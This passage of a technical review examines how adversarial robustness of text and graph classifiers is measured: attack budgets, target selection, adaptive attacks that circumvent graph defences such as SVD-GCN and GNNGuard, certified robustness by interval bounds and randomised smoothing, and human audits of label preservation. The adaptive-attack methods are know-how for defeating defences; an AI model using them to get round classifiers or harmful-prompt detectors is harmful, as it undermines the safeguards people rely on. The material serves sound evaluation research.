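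In Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, the search affects the perturbation budget itself. The attack first looks for the small group of words that holds a prediction in place, then replaces those. It may use 100 queries per text, and the share of words it may change depends on how many queries remain:

largest share = min(h_max, h_base + remaining queries / number of words)

Suppose h_base is 10% and h_max is 30%. For a 20-word review, the limit stays at 30% until fewer than four queries remain. For a 200-word review, it starts to fall once fewer than 40 remain. A fast search can therefore change more words than a slow one, so a higher success rate could come from either the search itself or the higher limit.

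Liang and colleagues report that language models used without training for the task were highly vulnerable, and that their attack was also the most effective against a fine-tuned model. But the models they tested include Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is very small by present standards, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests larger models on mathematics problems that GPT-4o rewrote at three levels of difficulty. In the hardest versions, the problem looks like a software bug report, and the classifier has to recognise that the user wants mathematics done. GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the easy versions, 98% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones. The smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 93%, 64% and 34%, and lightweight classifiers fell to almost zero on the hard versions.

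These scores suggest that stronger models handle heavy rewriting better but still make many errors. The researchers also used GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano to check that the three levels differed in difficulty as intended. If they adjusted the texts until those models scored poorly, that adjustment partly explains the low scores on the hard versions. The rewriting also goes far beyond swapping synonyms, so GPT-5's 36% error rate on hard texts isn't comparable to BERT's 10.6% under the strict attack.

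### Easier and harder target nodes

In graph experiments, the choice of targets can matter as much as the attack. Many papers follow the original Nettack experiments and attack 40 nodes that the network has classified correctly. Ten have the highest margin, ten have the lowest, and 20 are chosen at random. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a low margin means the network barely favored the correct class.

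Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection contains too few nodes with many neighbours. Their benchmark uses 50 targets per experiment, ten each from the nodes with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, plus ten chosen at random. On Cora, three strong attacks on undefended networks caused an average of 88% of nodes with one neighbour to be misclassified, compared with 61% of those with five and 6% of those with 14.

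Including degree in the selection lowered measured attack success by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and 15 on PubMed, a larger citation network. For one attack on PubMed it reached 26 points, with no change in the attack, the network or the budget.

The selection of targets also overrepresents well-connected nodes. The ten best-connected nodes are about 0.4% of Cora's 2,708 nodes but a fifth of the targets. An average over the five groups is therefore a poor estimate of how many nodes in the graph are vulnerable, and it hides differences between the groups. A random sample would give a better estimate, while separate results for each group show which nodes are at risk.

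The finding that well-connected nodes are robust also depends on the budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five edge changes per node, which can be enough to replace all the neighbours of a node that has two, but only a small share of the neighbours of a node that has 20. Mujkanovic and colleagues set budgets as a share of each node's degree and chose 20 targets from each of six degree ranges. They found the number of changes needed was usually proportional to degree. Well-connected nodes therefore look safe under a fixed budget of a few edges largely because the budget allows little change to their neighbourhoods.

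### A simple baseline and unstable rankings

The benchmark's figure of over 453,000 experiments is the total number of networks that Ngo and colleagues trained. They trained 354,501 of these to choose settings such as the number of layers, and 98,960 to evaluate attacks. The "seven attacks" are six published ones (Nettack, FGA, SGA, GOttack, PR-BCD and PGD) and the researchers' own simple baseline, L¹D-RND.

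The baseline does not use a classifier. For each change, it chooses with equal probability whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest feature values. Attacking 50 Cora nodes with one change each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack.

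The order of the attacks depended heavily on homophily, which is high in the citation networks and low in the benchmark's two Wikipedia networks. The table gives average ranks among the seven attacks on undefended networks, where 1 is best:

| Attack | Citation networks | Wikipedia networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND (baseline) | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Which attack did best also depended on the budget. With one edge change on citation networks, PR-BCD came first most often, though in only 4 of 12 cases. With two to five changes, Nettack came first in 36 of 48 cases. On a much larger network of arXiv papers, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and SGA was best throughout.

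The choice of network settings also affected measured attack success. Earlier papers often attacked a network with fixed settings, while Ngo and colleagues first chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on separate validation data. This raised or lowered measured success by 5.2 points on average. On two types of network, the baseline's success fell by about 9 points and its average rank worsened by 2.7 places.

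Many top-ranked attacks also lead by small margins. On Cora with one change, six attacks caused between 26.3% and 32.1% of targets to be misclassified at test time. The standard deviations are reported as about 0.04, which probably means 4 percentage points. Most gaps between attacks are no larger than that.

The baseline did surprisingly well against defended classifiers. On citation networks, it had the highest success in 19 of 45 defended settings at test time, and in 18 of 45 when the classifier was retrained on the changed graph. Ngo and colleagues therefore question how much the elaborate attacks have gained. But the changes in most of those attacks were planned against an undefended classifier, so the result may only show that such changes transfer badly to defended ones.

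### Attacks adapted to each defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to guide its search. The perturbation set stays the same, so any extra success comes from a better search. Mujkanovic and colleagues picked seven of 49 published defences before running any experiments, then built adaptive attacks for them.

Some defences were easy to get around. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attacker can avoid it by adding edges between similar nodes. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop. SVD-GCN replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its broad pattern, which removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. The adapted attack favours edges that survive the approximation, often links to nodes with many neighbours. This attack took three days to develop, but it brought accuracy on Cora-ML below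 24% with 2% of the edges changed.

Running an existing attack on the defended network isn't always enough to test its robustness. Many attacks choose edges by gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each edge would affect the network's error. If a defence ignores all edges below a similarity threshold, a slight change to one of them has no effect, so its gradient is zero and doesn't help the attack choose among them. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed or smoothed such filters during the search, then tested the resulting graph on the complete defence.

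They compared results over a range of budgets. For attacks on many nodes at once, they measured the area between the network's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges, because a defender would do better to discard the graph once the network falls below that accuracy. Adaptive attacks reduced the robustness scores by 40% on average, which is different from a 40-point drop in accuracy. For example, suppose the network's accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% to the other classifier's 65%. If an adaptive attack reaches 65% after changing 6% of the edges instead of 10%, the area shrinks by 40%.

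Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others were about as robust. They had looked better under ordinary attacks because those attacks wasted changes on edges that the defences removed. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation: most defences rely on some property that distinguishes original edges from added ones, and an attacker who knows the property can add edges that have it.

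This limits what we can conclude about defences from the 2026 benchmark. Its best defence on citation networks is GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. With one edge change, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets at test time. Ngo and colleagues assume that attackers and defenders don't know each other's methods, and they exclude attacks built to circumvent a particular defence. The 5.0% error rate is a fair estimate when the attacker doesn't know about GNNGuard, but it could be far too low when the attacker does.

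They did run PR-BCD directly on defended networks and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. That is weak evidence that adapting to a defence doesn't help, because they didn't redesign the attack around each defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues also included GNNGuard among the seven defences they attacked. Deleting edges worked unusually well against it, probably because a filter can remove false edges but can't restore missing ones. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because their budgets and datasets differ too much.

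In the benchmark, no attack at any budget changed any of GNNGuard's predictions on the Wikipedia network Chameleon, because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph. It removed them because the linked pages were so dissimilar, and after that, changing edges couldn't affect its predictions. The misclassification rate doesn't show how much accuracy GNNGuard lost by removing the edges, since the attacks target only nodes it had already classified correctly.

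Adaptive attacks don't solve the problem of changed labels. Mujkanovic and colleagues limit only the number of changed edges, and in their main results for single nodes they allow as many changes as the node has neighbours. In the block model of Gosch and colleagues, that budget was often enough to change a node's most likely class when the features were weak. In some of an adaptive attack's extra successes, the network's changed answer may therefore be correct.

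## What a proof of robustness covers

However well an evaluator adapts an attack to a defence, someone may later find a stronger one. A certificate rules out any successful attack within B(x), the set of altered inputs the tester allows, but it does not test whether that set is appropriate. The set may include versions whose correct label has changed.

Certificates are especially prone to this problem because they need a perturbation set with a simple mathematical description. For example, a proof can easily include a limit of two changed words, but not a requirement that the meaning stay the same.

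### Interval bounds over listed substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) starts from a list of allowed substitutes for each word. It then uses interval bound propagation to calculate, layer by layer, a lower and upper bound on each value in the network under any combination of substitutions. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no combination can change the prediction.

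Suppose the only substitute for "gripping" is "absorbing", and the network represents the two words as (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each number lies between 1 and 2. If the network classifies a review as positive when the two numbers add up to more than 2.5, both words pass with a sum of 3. But the intervals also allow (1, 1), which belongs to no word and adds up to 2, so the method can't certify the prediction. The method can therefore fail to certify robust predictions, though it never certifies one that isn't robust.

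Jia and colleagues reduced these misses by training the network on the worst case that the intervals allow. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the best network was 75.0% accurate under a genetic attack, and the certificates proved an accuracy of at least 74.2%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. A normally trained network of the same type was 7.9% accurate under attack. The robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

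The attacker may replace every word, which gives the median review 10³¹ versions, so the value of the proof depends on the lists of allowed substitutes. Each word has at most eight, taken from the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler also uses, and a language model filters out those that make the text much less probable. A study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives the lists some support. Readers gave the original label to texts altered by FGA, which draws on similar lists, almost as often as to untouched texts, but FGA could change at most a fifth of the words.

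The lists allow only one step from the original word. When Jia and colleagues followed neighbours of neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words formed a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This limits how much certification is desirable. If a classifier had a certificate for every text, its answer could not change at any step of a chain from "good" to "terrible". A classifier that classifies both ends correctly must therefore lack a certificate somewhere in between, unless the language model excludes one of the steps.

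Huang and colleagues, who ran the full checks of typing errors, combined interval bounds with a cap on the number of changes. They took every version of the text with one change and multiplied its distance from the original by the cap, which produced a shape that contains every version within the budget. Separate intervals for each letter would have allowed every letter to change at once.

Their typing errors are a narrower set than the name suggests. They count 2,951 versions of "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three errors. One, two or three of the sentence's 26 letters can be chosen in 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 ways, so each letter has exactly one allowed replacement. The same rule gives 1,436,025 altered versions of a 205-letter sentence, and adding the original gives 1,436,026, the size of their largest set. A proof over such a set covers "seen" typed as "sern" but not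 as "sewn", although w is as close to e on the keyboard as r is.

Interval bounds also work only for small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to certify anything for BERT.

### A vote among masked copies

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, has the network label each one, and takes a vote. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) alters the copies by hiding words.

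Take a 20-word review and copies that each keep two words and hide the other 18. There are 190 ways to choose the two words, so there are 190 different copies. An attacker now replaces any two words of the review. The number of copies that show neither replaced word is C(18, 2) = 153, or a share of 153/190 ≈ 0.805. These copies are the same as before, so their votes can't change. The other 37 may all switch sides, so the winning class is safe if its share p of the original vote satisfies:

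p − 37/190 > 1/2, or p > 69.5%

In whole votes, the winner needs 133 of the 190, because losing 37 would still leave it with 96, a majority. With 132 votes, it could fall to 95, exactly half.

Longer texts have too many copies to label, so researchers label a random sample. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%, which leaves up to a 5% chance that the method certifies a text wrongly. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so it gives no guarantee for the underlying network used on its own.

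Their published certificates are weaker than the one above because they allow for some of the 37 copies not having voted for the winner, and they estimate the winner's share among those copies by its share among all copies. In the example, this lowers the required vote to 62.1%. But an attacker can choose the words that matter most. Suppose that all 37 copies showing "gripping" or "superb" vote positive, along with 84 of the other 153. The positive class then has 121 votes, or 63.7%, which is enough for a certificate. If the attacker replaces both words with negative ones, the positive class can fall to 84 votes and lose.

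Their algorithm, as printed, also returns the first number of replaced words that fails the test instead of the last one that passes. Their results are consistent with this error. On short film reviews, they report a median certified radius (the number of changes a certificate covers) of one word when they hide only 20% of the words. Each word then appears in about 80% of the copies, so replacing it could overturn any majority. Their best medians, five words for news items and two for film reviews, are therefore probably one word too high.

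### When "great" becomes "terrible"

The calculation for masked copies doesn't use the meaning of the replacement words. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one whose true label stays the same, but the proof doesn't use this condition. A certificate for a review that contains "great" therefore also covers the same review with "great" replaced by "terrible".

Suppose the 20-word review is mostly a plot summary, and "great" is its only word of praise. Only 19 of the 190 copies show that word. If the network labels the other 171 positive, perhaps because most training reviews of similar films were positive, the vote passes the 133 needed. The certificate then proves that the vote stays positive when "terrible" replaces "great", so what it certifies here is over-robustness.

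How often a certificate covers label changes depends on whether a few words determine the label, so it is less likely to cover them for a long review that repeats its verdict. The accuracy of the masked classifiers is consistent with this. With 90% of words hidden, as in the example, accuracy was 91.1% for classifying news items by topic but 49.6% for short film reviews, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that heavy masking usually hides the few words that carry the sentiment.

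### Certificates that include insertions and deletions

The masking certificate covers only replacements, so it doesn't apply once an attacker inserts a word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cover insertions, deletions and replacements by deleting words from the copies instead of hiding them. If each word disappears with probability p, and the top two classes receive shares μ₁ and μ₂ of the vote, the certified radius in word edits is:

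r = log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p, rounded down

At p = 0.9, a vote of 90% to 10% gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 ≈ 4.8, so the certificate covers any four edits. Even a unanimous vote gives only six. (In practice, bounds estimated from a sample replace the exact shares.)

| Texts | Average length in words | Share of words deleted | Median certified radius | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing |
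|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News items | 38 | 80% | 2 | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 2 | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| Spam and legitimate emails | 228 | 90% | 6 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 8 | 94.2% | 92.1% |

The medians for emails and LUN are the highest possible at that deletion rate. Film reviews of similar length have a median of only two and lose the most accuracy. Huang, Marchant and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while the signs of fake news tend to be spread through the whole text. They also reran the masking method on AG News and found a median of two words, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported three to five for the same masking rates.

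A radius of two words is too large because it covers inserting "not" before "worth seeing", which reverses the meaning of a short review. It is also too small to cover most of the attacks described earlier. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler replaced about 11 words per news item.

The number of texts a certificate covers is a poor guide to what kinds of text it covers. For the median film review, the word lists allow 10³¹ texts, all of them rewordings that use near neighbours of the original words. The two-edit certificate covers far fewer, at least 10¹⁴, but these include texts that reverse the verdict and a lot of gibberish.

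### Word lists or unrestricted changes

Zeng and colleagues argue against word lists because a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. A proof that covers eight substitutes for a word doesn't cover a ninth that an attacker might try. A list also includes the errors of the similarity model that produced it. Chiang and Lee found that few of the words such models suggest are synonyms in the right sense.

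Smoothing can also use synonym lists, but bad entries then cause further harm. SAFER certifies the vote of a classifier's predictions on copies of a text whose words are replaced with randomly chosen synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's lists connect many unrelated words, and that accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when SAFER was used to gain some robustness.

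There is also a good logical argument for unrestricted changes. A proof that holds for a set of changes also holds for every subset. If a prediction stays the same under any two word replacements, it stays the same when both replacements are true synonyms, and nobody has to decide which words are synonyms.

This argument justifies trusting a certificate for changes that preserve the label, but not ranking classifiers by certified radius. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an unlimited radius, while responding to the word "terrible" gives a classifier a smaller one. Requiring the same answer for every possible replacement also limits the radius to a few words, so the proof doesn't cover texts in which ten words have been replaced with harmless synonyms.

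Unrestricted changes are reasonable for long emails or news articles, where a few edits rarely change the correct label. For the sentiment of a short review, a carefully checked list of allowed changes seems better, even though an attacker can make changes that aren't on it.

Another option is to consider only changes that rarely affect the label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates against attackers who append text to a prompt. Very large certified radii make sense in this case because a harmful request usually remains harmful whatever follows it. The method randomly deletes parts of the prompt and passes the rest to a detector, and its certified accuracy depends closely on how well the detector handles the original text. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to ranking search results, where edits are less likely to preserve the label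 because changing one name can determine whether a document answers a query.

### Local budgets in a graph proof

For graphs, the tester can often exclude label changes by choosing the fragile edges and budgets. In the five-paper example, a budget of two flips anywhere gives 56 graphs. A's correct field is physics on three of them, all of which require two flips at A. If the tester adds a local budget of one flip at A, 50 graphs remain, and A is a biology paper on every one. A proof of robustness over these 50 graphs also proves that the classifier is right about A on all of them.

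The tester could instead remove the links A–D and A–E from the fragile set. This also excludes the three physics graphs, but it leaves only 37 graphs and discards harmless cases, such as adding one link from A to a physics paper while keeping A's link to B. Both solutions require knowing how the links determine the correct label, which nobody knows exactly for Cora.

Bojchevski and Günnemann can compute exact certificates for local budgets because their network scores each node from its own features, then takes a weighted average of these scores across the graph. Each node's weight is the share of time that a random walk from the target spends there. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary set of flips, calculates which flips would most help the attacker, chooses the best ones allowed at each node, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is the worst graph the budgets allow, so it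 either proves the prediction robust or provides a counterexample.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also fix a spanning tree (a set of edges that connects the nodes without loops), so the attacker can't cut a node off completely. This removes some of the most drastic changes. However, they chose this rule to simplify the mathematics, and the attacker can still add links to nodes in other classes.

One of their findings shows why the share of certified nodes is a poor goal on its own. The random walk follows an edge with probability α and otherwise returns to the target node. Lowering α certified more nodes and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%, so they recommend setting it as low as accuracy allows. At α = 0, the network ignores edges and every prediction has a certificate for any budget. We can't tell from accuracy on the unaltered graph whether such a network would respond when a paper's links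 really point to another field.

More reassuringly, nodes surrounded by their own class were the most robust. It takes more changes to make another class the most likely one for these nodes, so the certificates were at least strongest where they should be.

### Separate limits for added and deleted edges

Randomised smoothing on graphs has to account for how few pairs of nodes are linked. Cora has 5,278 edges and about 3.66 million unlinked pairs. If each randomised copy of the graph flipped every pair with a probability of 1%, it would lose about 53 real edges and gain about 36,600 false ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann published a method in 2020 that avoids this by using different probabilities for adding and deleting edges. Liu and colleagues cite it among the probabilistic approaches. Its certificate gives separate limits for the number of edges an attacker adds and the number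 they delete.

These limits can differ even for the same vote. Suppose each copy drops every edge with probability 0.8 and never adds any. If the attacker adds r edges, a share 0.8ʳ of the copies contains none of them, and these copies vote as the original graph's copies do. If the attacker deletes r edges, the same share of the original copies had already lost all of them. The required votes are:

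for r added edges: p > 0.5 / 0.8ʳ

for r deleted edges: p > 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ʳ

A prediction with 75% of the vote is safe against three link deletions but only one addition. This difference is useful because deletions and additions pose different risks to the label. Deleting a paper's links removes evidence about its field, while adding links to papers in another field supplies evidence for that field.

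### Exact answers for a chosen set of edges

Liu and colleagues use a constraint solver to search for an allowed graph on which the network predicts another class. To save time, the solver starts with only the network's last layer and lets its inputs take any values within their bounds. If no other class can be predicted even then, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solver adds the previous layer and repeats the check.

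The robustness result is exact only for the fragile edges that the tester chose. In the tests with added edges on Cora, each node had one randomly chosen candidate edge. Cora has about 7.3 million possible directed additions, so the proofs covered roughly one in 2,700 of them and left the rest open to an attacker.

An exact proof of robustness can cover altered graphs that aren't meaningful. On MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules, only six predictions stayed the same whichever single edge was deleted. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adding or deleting edges easily produces invalid structures. Many of the altered graphs may therefore have no correct label to compare with the prediction, so the result may not show a severe weakness.

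For whole-graph classification, proofs quickly become too slow as the budget grows. On ENZYMES, whose graphs average about 33 nodes, the solver had 300 seconds per case and settled all 600 cases for one deletion but only 152 for five.

### Altered training labels and edges

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify predictions against changes to the training data. They divide the training labels or edges into k parts, train one network on each, and predict the class with the most votes. Changing one label or edge affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 60 of 80 networks vote for biology and 12 for physics, biology still wins after any 23 changes, but a 24th could produce a tie.

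Mislabelling other papers in the training data doesn't change the subject of the paper being tested. The premise that the correct answer stays the same therefore always holds for changed labels, and the proof needs no semantic constraint.

Each network has few labels to learn from. On Cora-ML, splitting the 843 training labels into 80 parts leaves about ten per network, and accuracy falls from 78.8% to around 40%. Gosch, Chen and colleagues add predicted labels, first by spreading the known labels along edges and then by using each network's most confident predictions. This restores accuracy to around 80%.

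For changed edges, the method splits Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 parts, so each network receives about ten. It then adds artificial links between papers that probably share a class, up to 20 times as many as the original graph had. Accuracy reaches around 76%, compared with 74.0% for a network that ignores edges and is therefore immune to any change in them. The evaluation rightly uses that network as the baseline and discards certified results that fall below it. The improvement is small, and the certificates probably hold largely because individual real edges have so little influence.

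Certifying against both kinds of change at once is even harder. On the smaller citation networks, the method could use only about ten parts and proved almost nothing, even for a single changed label or edge.

The budgets in these graph certificates are large compared with the number of links a typical paper has:

| Certificate | Network | Budget | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Cora-ML | At each node, one change fewer than it has links | 2.8 outgoing |
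| Liu and colleagues | Cora | Five deletions anywhere | 2.0 incoming |
| Gosch, Chen and colleagues | Cora-ML | At most 400 changes anywhere, with 800 parts | 5.7 in either direction |

The first budget comes from the setting that Bojchevski and Günnemann used for robust training. At weaker settings, their formula gives most nodes a budget of zero. A paper with three outgoing links is allowed no changes below strength nine, so a high share of certified nodes below that strength is little evidence that a typical paper's classification would withstand attacks on its own links.

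The budget of 400 is the most a vote among 800 networks could certify, and few predictions will come near it. But even a certificate for 12 changes covers deleting all the links of an average Cora-ML paper and replacing them with links to papers in another field. The classifier should then keep its original prediction if the new citations are false, but not in a case like the hijacked account, where the new links are real evidence.

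## How to choose, check and report the limits of a test

No single budget suits every test, because new links can be false evidence about one node and true evidence about another. An evaluator has to set the limits for each use and then check that they worked. Each step below depends on the earlier ones.

| Step | Texts | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and the threat model | Who reads the text, and what the writer can change | Which nodes and links the attacker controls |
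| Name what must stay the same | The label, the message or both | The label, and any rule that makes a graph valid |
| Choose the unit and range of the budget | Words or characters, plus the length of the candidate lists | Edge changes relative to each node's degree, plus any global cap |
| Put the constraint inside the search | Reject a bad word before the search can stop on it | Recompute the label, or forbid edits that could change it |
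| Audit a random sample of successes | Readers label the texts | A program, domain rule or reference classifier gives the label |
| Report results across budgets | One curve, corrected by the audit | One curve for each range of degrees |
| Add tests in which the label should change | Small edits written by people | Edits after which a program can compute the new label |

### Deciding the limits before the attack

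The threat model can affect the result more than the edits do. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that label a claim true or false. A language model rewrote each claim using persuasion techniques, such as turning it into a slogan. When the technique was picked at random, which suits a writer who gets one attempt, accuracy on the FEVER collection of claims fell by up to 17.9 percentage points, even though the classifiers also received the correct evidence. When the attacker could keep trying, by querying the classifier and picking the most damaging of 15 rewrites, accuracy fell to between 12.7% and 16.4%.

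Deciding what a perturbation must preserve can also determine the unit of the budget. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* tests classifiers that identify a study's design, such as a randomised trial, from its abstract. The design doesn't depend on the disease, so the test replaces medical terms, for example changing "colorectal cancer" to a bladder cancer. The budget is the share of detected medical terms that are replaced, set at 30%, 50% or 100%. The hardest version also deletes, inserts and swaps random words. The researchers say this leaves the label unchanged, but a random deletion could remove "randomized", which may be the only sign of the design.

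An evaluator can choose the range for a text budget by running a small pilot. Readers label randomly edited texts at several budgets, and the range ends where too few texts keep their original label. Edits from an attack are worse than random ones, so the pilot gives only a rough upper limit. For graphs, the evaluator can start at one edge change per node and stop well before the attacker could replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

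### Why the constraint belongs inside the search

A classifier can appear more robust than it is if the evaluator checks labels only after the attack has finished. Suppose an attack on "a gripping film from start to finish" replaces "gripping" with "tiresome" before trying "enthralling", and both words change the classifier's answer. The search stops at "tiresome", which the check then rejects because the review has become negative, so no error is recorded. A check during the search would reject "tiresome" and let the attack go on to find the real error with "enthralling".

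The check has to match the requirement. Leite and colleagues required only that a rewritten claim keep its label, so they rejected BERTScore as a filter. It gave a slogan a similarity of 0.45 to the original claim, although the slogan kept the claim's label. Evaluators can reserve a slow check, such as a language model, for candidates that have passed the quick checks and changed the classifier's answer. The later audit needs a different judge from any model used in the search.

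When a program can compute a graph's correct label, as in triangle counting, the search can recompute it after every edit. Otherwise the evaluator has to restrict the edits in advance, through local budgets or a list of links that the attacker may change.

### An audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly. An attack then changes its answer on 760 of these, which leaves 190 texts and a measured robust accuracy of 19%. The evaluator draws 200 of the 760 flips (altered texts that changed the classifier's answer) at random, and readers find that 140 still have their original label:

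share of flips that keep their label = 140 / 200 = 70%

flips that count = 0.70 × 760 = 532

corrected robust accuracy = (950 − 532) / 1,000 = 41.8%

A different sample of 200 would give a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6.4 points either side of 70%. So between 484 and 580 flips count, and robust accuracy is between roughly 37% and 47%.

The right range depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about these 1,000 texts or about similar texts in general. For similar texts in general, the range is about 37% to 47%, which allows for the 1,000 texts being a sample. For these 1,000 texts alone, it narrows to about 38% to 46%, because readers have already checked more than a quarter of the flips. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey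 and colleagues, 2026), draws a similar distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

Even 41.8% may be too high. It counts the other 228 texts as robust, but the attack stopped at the first flip for each text and might have found a label-preserving one if it had continued. The evaluator can test this by rerunning the search on the 60 rejected texts in the sample, with the rejected versions excluded. If readers accept a new flip for 30 of them, then about half of the 228 texts, or 114, probably have one too, which would lower robust accuracy to 30.4%. The true figure could be even lower, because the search may also have missed flips for the 190 texts that survived.

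### What readers should see and answer

Each reader should label a text without seeing the original, the classifier's answer or the name of the attack. Leite and colleagues hid the original claims from readers to avoid influencing them. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, had three experts check 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of attack or the models' scores. The experts judged separately whether the final answer and the reasoning had been preserved. For one attack, which adds steps, the answer was preserved in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning in 96.4%.

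The question should describe the label in everyday words. For a film review, it could be "Does the writer like this film?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". The third answer separates texts that the attack made unclear from texts whose verdict it reversed. The instructions shouldn't mention attacks, because a warning makes people look for faults. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human checks of altered images, also aims for task descriptions that don't prime participants. It warns against publishing the entry requirements, since people may then misrepresent themselves to qualify.

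The sample checked for label changes has to come from the attack's successes, because an attacker selects the edits that work. Leite and colleagues instead checked 690 rewrites, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques, and dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label 80% of the time or less. Among the rest, fewer than 1.5% of rewrites turned a true claim false or a false one true. If these changes are independent, up to 20% of claims could still have one or more of them among their 15 rewrites (1 − 0.985¹⁵), and an attacker who picks the worst rewrite would tend to find it. Even 20% is too few to explain most of the fall in accuracy. Thirty rewrites per technique is also a small sample, so a technique that preserved the label only 75% of the time would pass the 80% cutoff about one time in five.

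Mixing unaltered texts in with the altered ones shows how often readers disagree with the dataset's labels even without an attack. Morris and colleagues also suggest adding a few easy items with known answers and rejecting workers who do badly on them. Rejecting workers for their answers on attacked texts would be a mistake, because the audit is meant to measure those answers.

Having people read unaltered texts won't reveal every wrong label. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) studies detectors of machine-written text and found that 336 of 1,008 records labelled as human in one evaluation set contained machine text. Readers might well have missed this. The researchers confirmed the error by matching the records to the original collection, and they now repeat an automatic check whenever they draw a sample.

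### How many readers, and what to do when they disagree

For a fixed number of answers, adding texts usually helps more than adding readers per text. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers each label 50 altered reviews for each attack and dataset. If 70% of texts keep their label, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if the readers never make a mistake. Using five readers for each of 100 texts would require the same 500 answers and reduce the margin to about 9 points.

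Using only a handful of people is also risky because a reader who tends to call unclear reviews negative will do so throughout the test. A hundred answers from that reader therefore contain less information than one answer from each of 100 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters on a toxicity dataset from 9 to 20. People probably disagree less about film reviews than about toxicity, so three to five readers per text may be enough if many different people take part.

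The evaluator should choose the voting rule before seeing the readers' answers. In the invented audit, 140 texts kept their label by a majority of five readers. Suppose only 120 did so with at least four votes. The stricter rule gives 456 valid flips and a robust accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 41.8% under the majority rule. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on unclear texts. It also helps to report how well the readers agree. *EST-PRM* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for its experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

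### Correcting for mistakes by readers and models

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a language model's judgements with a sample that people have labelled. In an audit, let q₁ be the share of label-preserving texts that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of label-changed texts that it rejects. Then:

true share = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

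The formula also applies to human readers. If their votes match the dataset on 95% of untouched texts, q₁ is about 0.95. If they recognise changed labels equally well, the 70% in the invented audit becomes 0.65 / 0.90 ≈ 72%, and robust accuracy drops from 41.8% to 40.1%.

Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a weak judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, labels all 760 flips, and people label the sample of 200 to measure the judge's errors. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 9.8 points. The margin was 6.4 points with the 200 human labels alone, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring this judge. With a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text, the margin is about 5 points, slightly better than with the human labels alone.

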